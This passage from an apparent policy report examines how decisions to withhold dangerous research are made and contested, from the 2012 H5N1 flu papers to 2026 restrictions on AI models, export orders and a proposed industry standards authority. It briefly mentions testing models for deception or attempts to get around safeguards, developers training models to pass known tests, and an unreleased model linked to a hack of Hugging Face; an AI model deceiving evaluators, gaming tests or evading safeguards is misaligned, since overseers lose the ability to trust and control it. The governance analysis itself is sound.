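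The board's members published their reasons in *Science* on January 31, 2012, in an article that the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Appendix B* (2013) includes among the official statements on the dispute. They argued that the possible harm from full publication exceeded the benefits. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the benefits they considered included new treatments, vaccines and better monitoring of wild birds. They worried mainly about deliberate misuse and secondarily about accidents in other laboratories. The article let readers see what the board had weighed and gave flu researchers who disagreed specific claims to answer.

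### Why the board changed its mind

The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012 to consider revised manuscripts, hear from both scientists and receive confidential briefings. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision.

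The board's vote on Fouchier's paper was twelve to six, exactly the two-thirds share that ANSI's code gives as an example for approving a standard. ANSI's rules did not apply to the board, but the vote would have fallen short of that share if one supporter had changed sides, which shows how much disagreement remained about the paper.

The board gave several reasons for the reversal. It found that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse. It also cited the value of international cooperation on flu, which depends on countries sharing information, and new evidence that the findings could help with disease surveillance. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* noted that the board's statement did not elaborate on the surveillance evidence. Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication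 of Mutant-Flu Studies* that he thought the members had come to understand the public health implications better.

Some of the evidence had clearly changed. Fouchier had explained, for example, that the ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air did not die of it, although press reports had given many people the impression that they did. But outsiders could not judge how much the confidential briefings had mattered, or whether the members had understood them correctly. A board that relies on secret evidence can publish its votes and general reasons, as this one did, but it cannot give critics the means to check them.

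The board could only make recommendations, which went to the director of NIH and then to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who was to consult the rest of the government, according to NSABB's press statement (2012). In April, NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the secretary accepted the board's advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

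### The complaint about the March meeting

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher on the board, opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. In April 2012, he wrote to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers for the March meeting in a way that would produce the result they got. He complained that the board had heard too much from people with an interest in publication and too little from disinterested experts. His letter leaked to the press. NIH rejected the accusation. (Osterholm also directed CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota center whose news service covered the dispute closely.)

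The votes do not show who was right. Osterholm's side lost on Fouchier's paper, but the decision on Kawaoka's was unanimous, so everyone who voted accepted at least part of the new case for publication. A one-sided list of speakers could still have changed a few votes on Fouchier's paper. Under ANSI's code, this would be a question of due process or dominance, and the committee's critics could appeal on those grounds.

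The board had no comparable system. Osterholm's complaint went to NIH, which had funded both studies, staffed the board and would help decide what to do with the board's advice. Even if NIH handled the complaint honestly, it was reviewing its own conduct. An independent reviewer with access to the confidential material could have checked whether the board had heard a fair selection of the evidence, without deciding whether the papers were dangerous.

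### Why selective sharing failed

The board's chair said its recommendation was not meant to restrict access for people with a legitimate need to know, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Under the original plan, described in *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the public would read redacted papers and authorized researchers would receive the full versions.

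Nobody managed to set up a system for sharing the full papers only with approved researchers. Someone would have had to hold the papers, decide which researchers in which countries qualified, and stop recipients from passing the details on. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, experts doubted that anyone could build such a system quickly and favored publishing the papers in full after a delay. American officials also faced legal obstacles, including export controls and the law on public access to government records.

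This failure affected the board's choice in March. In December, members could vote for redaction believing that public health laboratories would still receive the details. By March there was no way to share them, so redaction would also have kept them from people trying to detect a pandemic early. Some members may have supported publication because the compromise they preferred was no longer available.

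Dutch officials also required Fouchier to get an export license before sending the revised paper to *Science*, and they granted one in April 2012. His medical center later challenged the requirement in court. A Dutch court upheld it in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether such a paper needs a license. The challenge came too late to affect publication, but it gave the researchers a hearing before judges who had not made the decision.

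Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who had served on the board, wrote in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws without human guidance. The company withheld the model from the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected technology companies and organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

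Anthropic made this decision itself, though it had discussed the model with US officials. It published its reasons along with test results, so other security researchers could at least debate whether the danger justified the restriction. But Anthropic also chose the partners, and it announced no way for excluded organizations to appeal. A security company without access would have to compete with others that had it. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days on what it had learned, but set no date for reconsidering the restriction.

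Selective access, which the flu board could not make work, is much easier with an AI model. A developer can let a partner use the model on the developer's own computers, watch for misuse and cut off access later. A scientific paper offers no such control once someone has read it. A developer can also withhold some of a model's capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in September it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, because the model had reached a "critical" threshold. Outsiders can compare such a decision with a threshold announced in advance, though here OpenAI both set the threshold and judged whether the model had reached it.

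### The June export order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to advanced models before release. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the review would be voluntary, last up to 30 days and focus on cybersecurity and other national security concerns. The order expressly ruled out creating a licensing requirement.

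Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to Axios. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains.

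The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Anthropic said the order cited "national security authorities". Outsiders therefore could not tell what danger the department had found, what evidence it had, whether it had considered a less drastic measure, or whether Anthropic had been able to respond before the order took effect.

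The legal basis was new as well. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026), the department treated access to a model as an export. If the controlled item was the model itself, this was also the first time the department had applied its export rules to a model, as distinct from its source code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). An essay in the Harvard Law Review describes these rules as a poor fit and notes that the department rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights in 2025.

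Anthropic had few ways to appeal. Under the department's general rules, a company harmed by an export decision can ask a senior official to reconsider it, but that official works for the same department. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from most of the court review that ordinarily applies to federal agencies, although a company can still argue in court that an order violates the Constitution.

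About two weeks after the order, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, the letter lifted the license requirement for a list of specific organizations and for foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Anthropic decided who could use its most capable model in April, but by late June the government was approving the list. Anthropic restored both models on July 1, after 19 days.

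The short duration limited the harm, and urgency is a good reason to act before holding a hearing. If the department believed that foreign attackers were about to misuse the models, it could not reasonably wait for a 45-day comment period. But it could have published a summary of its reasons and a date for reconsidering the order. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein objected that the United States has great power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it.

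### GPT-5.6 and reviews in secret

On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations that the government had vetted. The decision was formally voluntary, but Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says OpenAI made it under pressure from the administration. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would hurt its business.

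A request of this kind is harder to challenge than an order. Anthropic could in principle have challenged Commerce's decision in court, but if OpenAI had complained about its restriction, the government could have replied that the company had agreed to it. Organizations that the government did not approve were in an even weaker position, because OpenAI, not the government, had formally refused them access. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the June order alone.

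Other decisions may be unknown to the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people had realized, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compared this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approved of the government's handling of the encryption problem. He could not establish why the administration keeps the reviews quiet. Secrecy about a model's capabilities can protect the public, but it is harder to see how publishing the number of rejected models would be dangerous.

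### The cryptographic findings

In 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI independently discovered that some of the cryptography used on the internet was weaker than people had thought. Both told the US government. The NSA and two other government offices announced the discoveries on December 2 and said they did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

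In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries (Anthropic, 2026). They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They did not mention consulting independent cryptographers or other countries, although people around the world rely on the same cryptography. They announced no appeal process or date for reviewing the restrictions.

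Anthropic had been more open about earlier results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July, described two research advances that did not affect any system in use. On November 30, Anthropic also published its paper on lattice problems, which posed no practical threat to ML-KEM. The companies therefore seem to follow a sensible rule of publishing a finding unless it endangers systems that people already use. But outsiders cannot check how the companies applied this rule in December, which leaves them in much the same position as the cryptographers who suspected Dual_EC_DRBG and had to rely on the NSA's word.

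Partial disclosure caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that in the days around the government's announcement, even cybersecurity experts had trouble working out how serious the problem was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. The December 5 statement was partly meant to calm people. A body that withholds the details of a danger may still need to publish a credible estimate of how serious it is, and an estimate from a reviewer with no stake in the matter would be easier to believe.

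### Whether to slow the research

The companies restricted what they published, but the government also asked them to pause the research itself. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Geo News, cites unnamed sources as saying that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's pause reportedly began in October and Google's in November. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied. The joint statement did not mention a pause.

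Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research if the government classified it. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

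Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. Companies and governments need time to repair systems before attackers learn of a weakness. But she argues that cryptography has become strong because researchers openly attack it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She expects that if American researchers stopped, adversaries could still find the same weaknesses, and defenders would learn of them later.

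*Fortune* disclosed that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the subject. Her argument does not depend on that interest. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which is good evidence that others could too. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

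The best reason for a pause is the risk of theft. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei. During a pause, the companies would not produce new results that could be stolen. This is a reasonable argument for a short pause while the companies improve their security, but a weaker one for a long pause, because foreign researchers can make progress without stealing anything. Without a published end date, the public cannot tell whether a pause will be short or long.

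Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument in their joint statement. If the Reuters report is right, they endorsed the case against slowing research while their own work was on hold.

The table sets out the procedure behind each of the AI decisions, as far as it is public.

| Question | Mythos Preview, April | Export order, June | GPT-5.6, June | Cryptographic findings, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
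| Who decided? | Anthropic | Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the government's request | Anthropic and OpenAI, after consulting the government |
| Who was heard? | US officials | Not disclosed | US officials | US officials |
| Were reasons published? | Yes, with test results | No, the order is unpublished | Only in general terms | Yes, without methods or dates |
| Could anyone appeal? | No process announced | To the same department, with little court review | No process announced | No process announced |
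| When was the review due? | No date, but a report within 90 days | No date announced | No date announced | No date announced |

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027. The natural time to review the decision to withhold the cryptographic findings is when most other organizations have done the same. Publishing the weaknesses would then do less harm, and cryptographers could check whether the secrecy had been justified. Older systems may take much longer to replace, so someone would have to decide how many people can still be using them when the weaknesses are published.

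### Keeping models inside the company

Developers may soon face a broader choice than whether to restrict one capability. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November 24 report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) wrote that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the safety problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

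A model can be dangerous even when its developer keeps it internal. Mills reported that unreleased models had caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic told Axios that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of a model. A decision to withhold a model may look cautious but also give the developer an advantage over competitors and customers, because it could use the model to speed up its own research.

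A decision to withhold an unannounced model would be the least visible kind. Nobody outside the company would know there was a decision to question, and even the pre-release reviewer proposed for the industry might never see the model. By contrast, customers noticed when Fable 5 disappeared, and journals knew they were holding the flu papers. Employees would be the main source of information, and several told Axios they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even when doing so was costly. Neither reply included a way for employees who disagreed, or anyone else, to appeal.

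## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

When AI developers withheld models in 2026, people outside the companies and the government had no formal way to contest the decision. In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test the most capable models before release. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to found one. They modeled it on a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members, but without the government supervision that such organizations usually have.

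### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, Hassabis argued that AI was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it and that competition left companies too little time to deal with the risks. He suggested that the United States set up a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

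The body would choose a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". Any organization with such a model would become a "Frontier Lab", regardless of its country or whether it published the model's weights. Less capable models would be exempt, which would spare most startups and universities. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards.

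At first, labs would voluntarily share models for review "up to 30 days before release". This is a maximum, so a developer that shared its model two days before release would comply. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, described the period as at least 30 days, which would be much stricter. Once the tests proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

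During the voluntary phase, each developer would still decide whether to release its model. In the mandatory phase, a failed test would keep the model off the US market, so the body would be deciding whether to withhold it. Neither phase would clearly cover a model that a developer used only internally, because the review comes before release.

Hassabis expected most of the body's funding to come from industry, since it would need expensive computing and staff who could earn high salaries at the labs. Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but he did not say how many. The labs would help develop the first tests. Later, the body would write some tests itself and keep them secret so that developers could not train models to pass them.

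He also proposed that the body could coordinate the labs in slowing development if the risks became serious enough. This would be its greatest power, but he did not explain who would decide to use it or what would happen to a lab that refused. It is also the part of the proposal most likely to violate antitrust law if companies carry it out privately. After the Professional Engineers ruling, they could not defend a joint slowdown just by arguing that competition was dangerous. Federal supervision might help, because courts have exempted some conduct by securities self-regulators from antitrust law when a federal agency closely supervised it.

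### From the White House to a private plan

The proposal quickly won industry support. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. All three run companies whose models the body might test, so their approval is weak evidence of how demanding the tests would be. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, thought the idea better than direct government regulation.

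Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would oversee the new body. Kahn explains that no other federal agency has clear legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and supervise them. This made the SEC a convenient choice, though its experience is with securities, not biological or cybersecurity threats. By mid-September, law professor Gadinis's *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) had described a Treasury version of the plan, in which the body would report to a Treasury official instead.

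The draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead "on their own, without government oversight", and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or in early 2027.

The planned body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The founders' working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. These details come from unnamed sources, and the reports do not specify what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

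### How FINRA works

U.S. law generally requires brokerages that deal with the public to belong to FINRA. Expulsion can therefore end a brokerage's business, which gives it a strong reason to follow FINRA's rules and pay its fines. Without a similar law requiring membership in an AI authority, a developer that the authority expelled could keep selling its models.

FINRA must file a proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comments. Of ten entries in the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* issued between October 15 and November 23, 2026, six were for changes that took effect immediately, mostly on technical trading matters, although the public could still comment on them. Others needed the SEC's approval. For one change, about arbitration, the SEC opened formal proceedings to decide whether to approve it.

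FINRA reserves 12 seats on its board for public members, 10 for industry and one for its chief executive. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), seven of the industry seats are assigned by firm size, including three for small firms, so the largest brokerages cannot take them all. The board appoints its own public members from candidates chosen by its nominating committee.

FINRA also decides individual disciplinary cases. A brokerage that loses before a hearing panel can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. In a rule filing, FINRA (2016) proposed to expand the council to 15 members, with more from outside the industry than from within it. The appeals can deal with the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, whereas ANSI guarantees only procedural appeals. For a developer whose model had failed a safety test, FINRA's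 system would be the more useful precedent.

The table compares FINRA with the two AI proposals.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal, agency not named | None |
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | Not reported |
| Board | 12 public, 10 industry, chief executive | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not reported |
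| Participation | Generally compulsory | Voluntary at first | Not reported |
| Outside approval of rules | SEC | Not specified | Not reported |
| Outside appeals | SEC, then courts | Not specified | Not reported |

If the companies go ahead without the government, they will copy FINRA's industry funding and expertise but not the supervisor that can reject its rules and overturn its decisions. The result may be more like an ordinary private standards body than like FINRA.

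### FINRA's proposed industry majority

FINRA's public majority resulted from a scandal at its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, and academics noticed that they avoided odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and raised the dealers' profits. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, recounts in its *FINRA Governance Review* that the NASD had long known the facts and done nothing to protect the public.

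In August 1996, the SEC found that Nasdaq dealers had unduly influenced the NASD's regulatory work. To settle the case, the NASD accepted 14 undertakings, one of which required substantial public and non-industry representation in its governance. FINRA's *Notice to Members 97-75* (1997) describes a reorganization meant to honor the settlement while allowing quicker decisions.

FINRA now wants to give the industry a majority on its board, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The SEC's list confirms that FINRA has proposed by-law changes and that comments were due by December 4, but it does not give the number of seats. Bureaucracy Times reports that the board would have 13 to 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public ones. Excluding the chief executive, public governors would hold between 5 of 12 seats and 9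 of 19. Industry could also hold majorities on the nominating and regulatory policy committees, but the audit committee would keep its public majority.

FINRA argues that the main conflict ended when the NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006. It also points to its independent adjudicators, its staff's control over enforcement decisions and the SEC's supervision. The sale did remove one serious conflict, but the public majority remained. The SEC approved the new organization's governance in a 2007 order (Federal Register 2007), and FINRA's articles still require more public governors than industry ones. This weakens FINRA's argument somewhat, although the 1996 undertaking was still in force in 2007 and FINRA must now ask the SEC separately for relief from it.

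The change to the nominating committee may matter as much as the extra board seats. If the board keeps appointing public governors, industry representatives could choose the people meant to check them. Even with a public majority, an AI standards body could have the same problem if its founders picked the first public members.

FINRA's critics already consider it too lenient. Kahn cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to warn investors about high-risk brokerages this way. SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigators, who may benefit from criticism of brokerages, and one year is a short period, but labeling none of the 13 is still a poor start. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional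 multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

PIABA thinks the problem is getting worse. In testimony to Congress quoted in PIABA's *FINRA’s Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing*, its representative accused FINRA of appeasing the industry to survive lawsuits and political attacks, and of changing its arbitration program without notice.

The Heritage Foundation's *Reforming FINRA* makes nearly the opposite criticism, that an organization with a public majority is no longer a true self-regulator. Project 2025, a conservative blueprint from the same foundation, proposed abolishing FINRA and giving its work to the SEC. The two sides disagree about whom FINRA should answer to, but their criticisms show that government supervision has not settled whether it is legitimate.

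### How the plan compares with ANSI's requirements

The September reports describe the AI authority's tasks but not its rules of procedure, so they do not show whether it would meet any of the ANSI requirements. The table instead assesses Hassabis's proposal, which is more detailed but which the companies may or may not follow.

| ANSI requirement | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Unknown | Labs and outside auditors would help develop tests, but he did not mention customers or the public |
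| Balance | Unknown | Some groups would have board seats, without numbers or limits |
| Lack of dominance | Unknown | Industry would pay most of the cost, but safeguards are not specified |
| Notice of new work | Unknown | Not mentioned |
| Coordination with existing standards | Unknown | He hoped for international standards but did not propose a process for resolving conflicts |
| Public review of drafts | Unmet | The body would keep some tests secret |
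| Answers to objections | Unknown | Not mentioned |
| Consensus vote | Unknown | The body would set the benchmarks, by an unspecified method |
| Appeals | Unknown | Not mentioned |
| Regular revision | Met | Updates would be perhaps quarterly, far more often than ANSI's five years |

There is a good reason for the one unmet requirement, since a test loses much of its value if developers can train a model on the answers. The body could still hold a public review of how it writes, protects and scores the tests, and keep only the questions secret. Outsiders could then dispute the method, but they would have to trust somebody else to check whether the questions were good.

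Quarterly updates would be hard to fit into ANSI's timetable. Under ANSI's rules, a disputed project can take 195 days to reach the end of public review, which is more than two quarters. The AI body would probably have to put the methods in a standard and let its staff update individual tests. This would be faster, but staff would then make many of the decisions that developers and critics care about most.

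A board that appears balanced could still have an industry majority. A company that publishes its model's weights is an open-source developer, but it may also compete with the founders, and ANSI would probably count it as a producer because it makes AI models. An academic expert could be hard to classify if a lab paid for their research. ANSI's usual limit would allow five producers on a safety committee of 15. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each took a seat, two would remain for all other developers, including open-source companies.

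### Money, secrecy and access

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on July 23, accepts that a body like FINRA could be reasonable but raises five unresolved questions. Two of its three authors, Vinh Nguyen and Elham Tabassi, previously held senior AI positions at the NSA and NIST. The third, Kat Duffy, directs the council's LEAD AI program.

Their first concern was independence. Evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate reminded them of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the investments they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They cited FINRA's majority of public governors as a partial answer, though the November proposal has since made it less reassuring. They also warned that public governors can acquire conflicts of interest after joining.

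National security is another difficulty, because an AI tester's findings, unlike those from FINRA's examinations, might include secrets that a foreign government could use as weapons. A body with early access to every leading lab's models would also be an exceptionally valuable target for spies. The public could lose a credible defender if intelligence agencies took control of the body, but if it avoided sensitive questions, the country might first learn about a dangerous capability from an adversary.

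The authors expect allied governments to hesitate before accepting an American, industry-funded body as a judge of international standards. Americans may not trust a body that tests for cyberattacks but ignores their concerns about jobs, privacy and inequality. Broader tests could win more support, but they would also involve the body in political questions that engineers have no special authority to settle.

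Access and talent are more practical problems. Outside evaluators currently get access to models at each company's discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. Even an evaluator with an independent board would have little independence if a lab could refuse it access to the next model. The people able to do this testing also increasingly work for private companies.

The paper's last question is about measurement. Models soon reach the top scores on existing benchmarks, many results lack a stated margin of uncertainty, and a certificate may become outdated when a developer changes the system. A model could therefore pass a fair and carefully documented test that does not measure the danger.

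The proposal's main remedy for industry influence is to separate three functions: specifying what counts as safe, building testing infrastructure, and evaluating models. Money from AI companies should not influence the specifications, but the companies could pay for shared testing tools, for instance through the engineering group MLCommons.

Requiring non-industry funding would guard against the most obvious pressure on the people who write the rules, but it leaves open who would pay them. Government money could bring political influence, and some philanthropic donors may own shares in AI companies. A compulsory fee on developers, with no say over how the body spent it, might be a workable compromise, but it would not meet the plan's funding condition.

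### Voluntary rules and the Constitution

Kahn reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understands the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones. Bengio also wants independent auditors to check whether companies meet the standards. Hassabis had already proposed making the tests mandatory once the voluntary ones were shown to work, but he did not say who would decide that they worked, or by when. If the labs had a large say in that decision, they could keep delaying the mandatory tests.

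Other critics doubt that companies can regulate themselves. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called self-regulation "not viable", and Bill Gates said it was not enough for AI. Kahn adds that even mandatory tests for the US market would miss a powerful model that a foreign government built for its own military.

Making the tests mandatory would raise a constitutional problem. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law. Frazier sees a serious case for delegating authority to private experts, since the government has less AI expertise than the labs, its procedures are slow, and other countries might accept independent evaluations more readily than American government ones. But he considers the case incomplete, because audited self-regulation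 has failed in recurring ways and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may underestimate.

The Constitution limits how far the government can delegate its powers to private organizations, and courts check whether a public agency keeps control. In 2024, a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling one brokerage until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that could keep models off the market would probably need similar review. It would have to be fast, because a delay of a few months could use up most of a model's commercial life.

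The companies' private authority might avoid this problem because the government would not be delegating power to it. But it would have to rely on voluntary cooperation and could not expect the antitrust protection that sometimes comes with federal supervision. Government backing would help the body enforce its decisions, but it would also make them more vulnerable to constitutional challenge.

### Gadinis's accounting model

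Gadinis, of the University of California, Berkeley, is wary of government supervision for a different reason. He argues that after the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in Trump v. Slaughter, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, and that a supervisor of AI standards would too. He quotes a post in which President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

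Gadinis thinks the companies have already built much of what a regulator would require. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, about 450 of them in the past year. It draws on precedents and can refer a case to the chief executive. It once blocked the use of real-time facial recognition in police body cameras. This may be one of the closest examples of a routine procedure for withholding a capability. But Gadinis argues that nobody independent checks whether companies follow their own procedures. He would add a written standard and auditors to verify that each lab met it.

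His model is accounting. In 1973, professional accounting bodies founded an international committee to write standards, and for about 25 years it worked much like a club. The SEC refused to recognize the rules unless the committee changed. In 2001, a reorganization separated the standard-setting board from the industry that paid for it. The board's members began working full-time and gave up their ties to firms, and a foundation outside their control paid them. In 2009, a new monitoring board gave securities regulators a veto over appointments but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

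The history supports independence, but the accounting committee became independent only because a powerful regulator refused to accept its rules otherwise. The AI companies' plan includes no outside authority with that power. The change from club to independent board also took 28 years, and AI developers are already deciding whether to withhold models. To follow Gadinis's advice, the three founders could give up control of appointments and money at the start, before they have a disputed decision to protect.

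### The White House Accord

Five days after the report on the private authority, the White House released an accord with AI companies. It calls on them to monitor risks, establish internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published dates agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

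By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

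The companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls. An auditor hired this early could help identify weaknesses, but one that helped design the controls would later be judging its own advice. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

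The planned authority could fill it, since certifying auditors is one of its reported tasks. But three of the six companies that agreed to the deadlines would then be founders of the body that decides who can audit them. They would also probably have hired their first auditors before its certification rules existed.

### A stock exchange's proposed rules

The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange for companies that commit to long-term policies, has separately proposed rules on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards. The rules would require an annual independent examination and public reporting, according to the exchange's announcement (*Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC*, Traders Magazine, December 1, 2026).

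Stock exchanges are self-regulatory organizations under the SEC's supervision, so this proposal already has a legal route to approval that includes public comment. It does not require a new executive order or an agreement by the AI companies to found a new body. Public reports would also give outsiders more to examine than a private audit under the accord.

Coverage is the weakness, because exchange rules ordinarily bind only companies listed on that exchange, and a developer that disliked them could list elsewhere. Larger exchanges could adopt similar rules, but they compete for listings and would have a reason to avoid being the strictest. An annual examination would also come too late for most decisions to withhold a model, though investors could use it to check whether a company had followed its own policy in making them.

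## How the procedures fail: the cases compared

The companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI have not published its rules of procedure, so they can still learn from disputes in which other bodies' rules failed. The table compares nine such disputes. Some entries in the third column are allegations that the accused deny.

| Case | Requirement under strain | Who exploited or suspended it | Formal rules broken? | What followed |
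|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrolevel, 1971 | Due process | A rival manufacturer and the subcommittee's chairman | Probably not, since a chairman could reply alone | Damages; ASME began publishing its interpretations |
| Allied Tube, 1980 | Balance | Steel conduit makers | No, according to the NFPA's board | Treble damages; new voting rules |
| Office Open XML in Sweden, 2007 | Balance | Late joiners, many linked to Microsoft | Yes, one participant voted more than once | The institute annulled the vote and later changed its rules |
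| Office Open XML at ISO and the IEC, 2008 | Consensus and due process | Countries that joined late; officials who limited discussion | Yes, the final text was late | Four failed appeals |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, 2006 | Openness | The NSA | No breach established | NIST dropped the generator after a leak and revised its principles |
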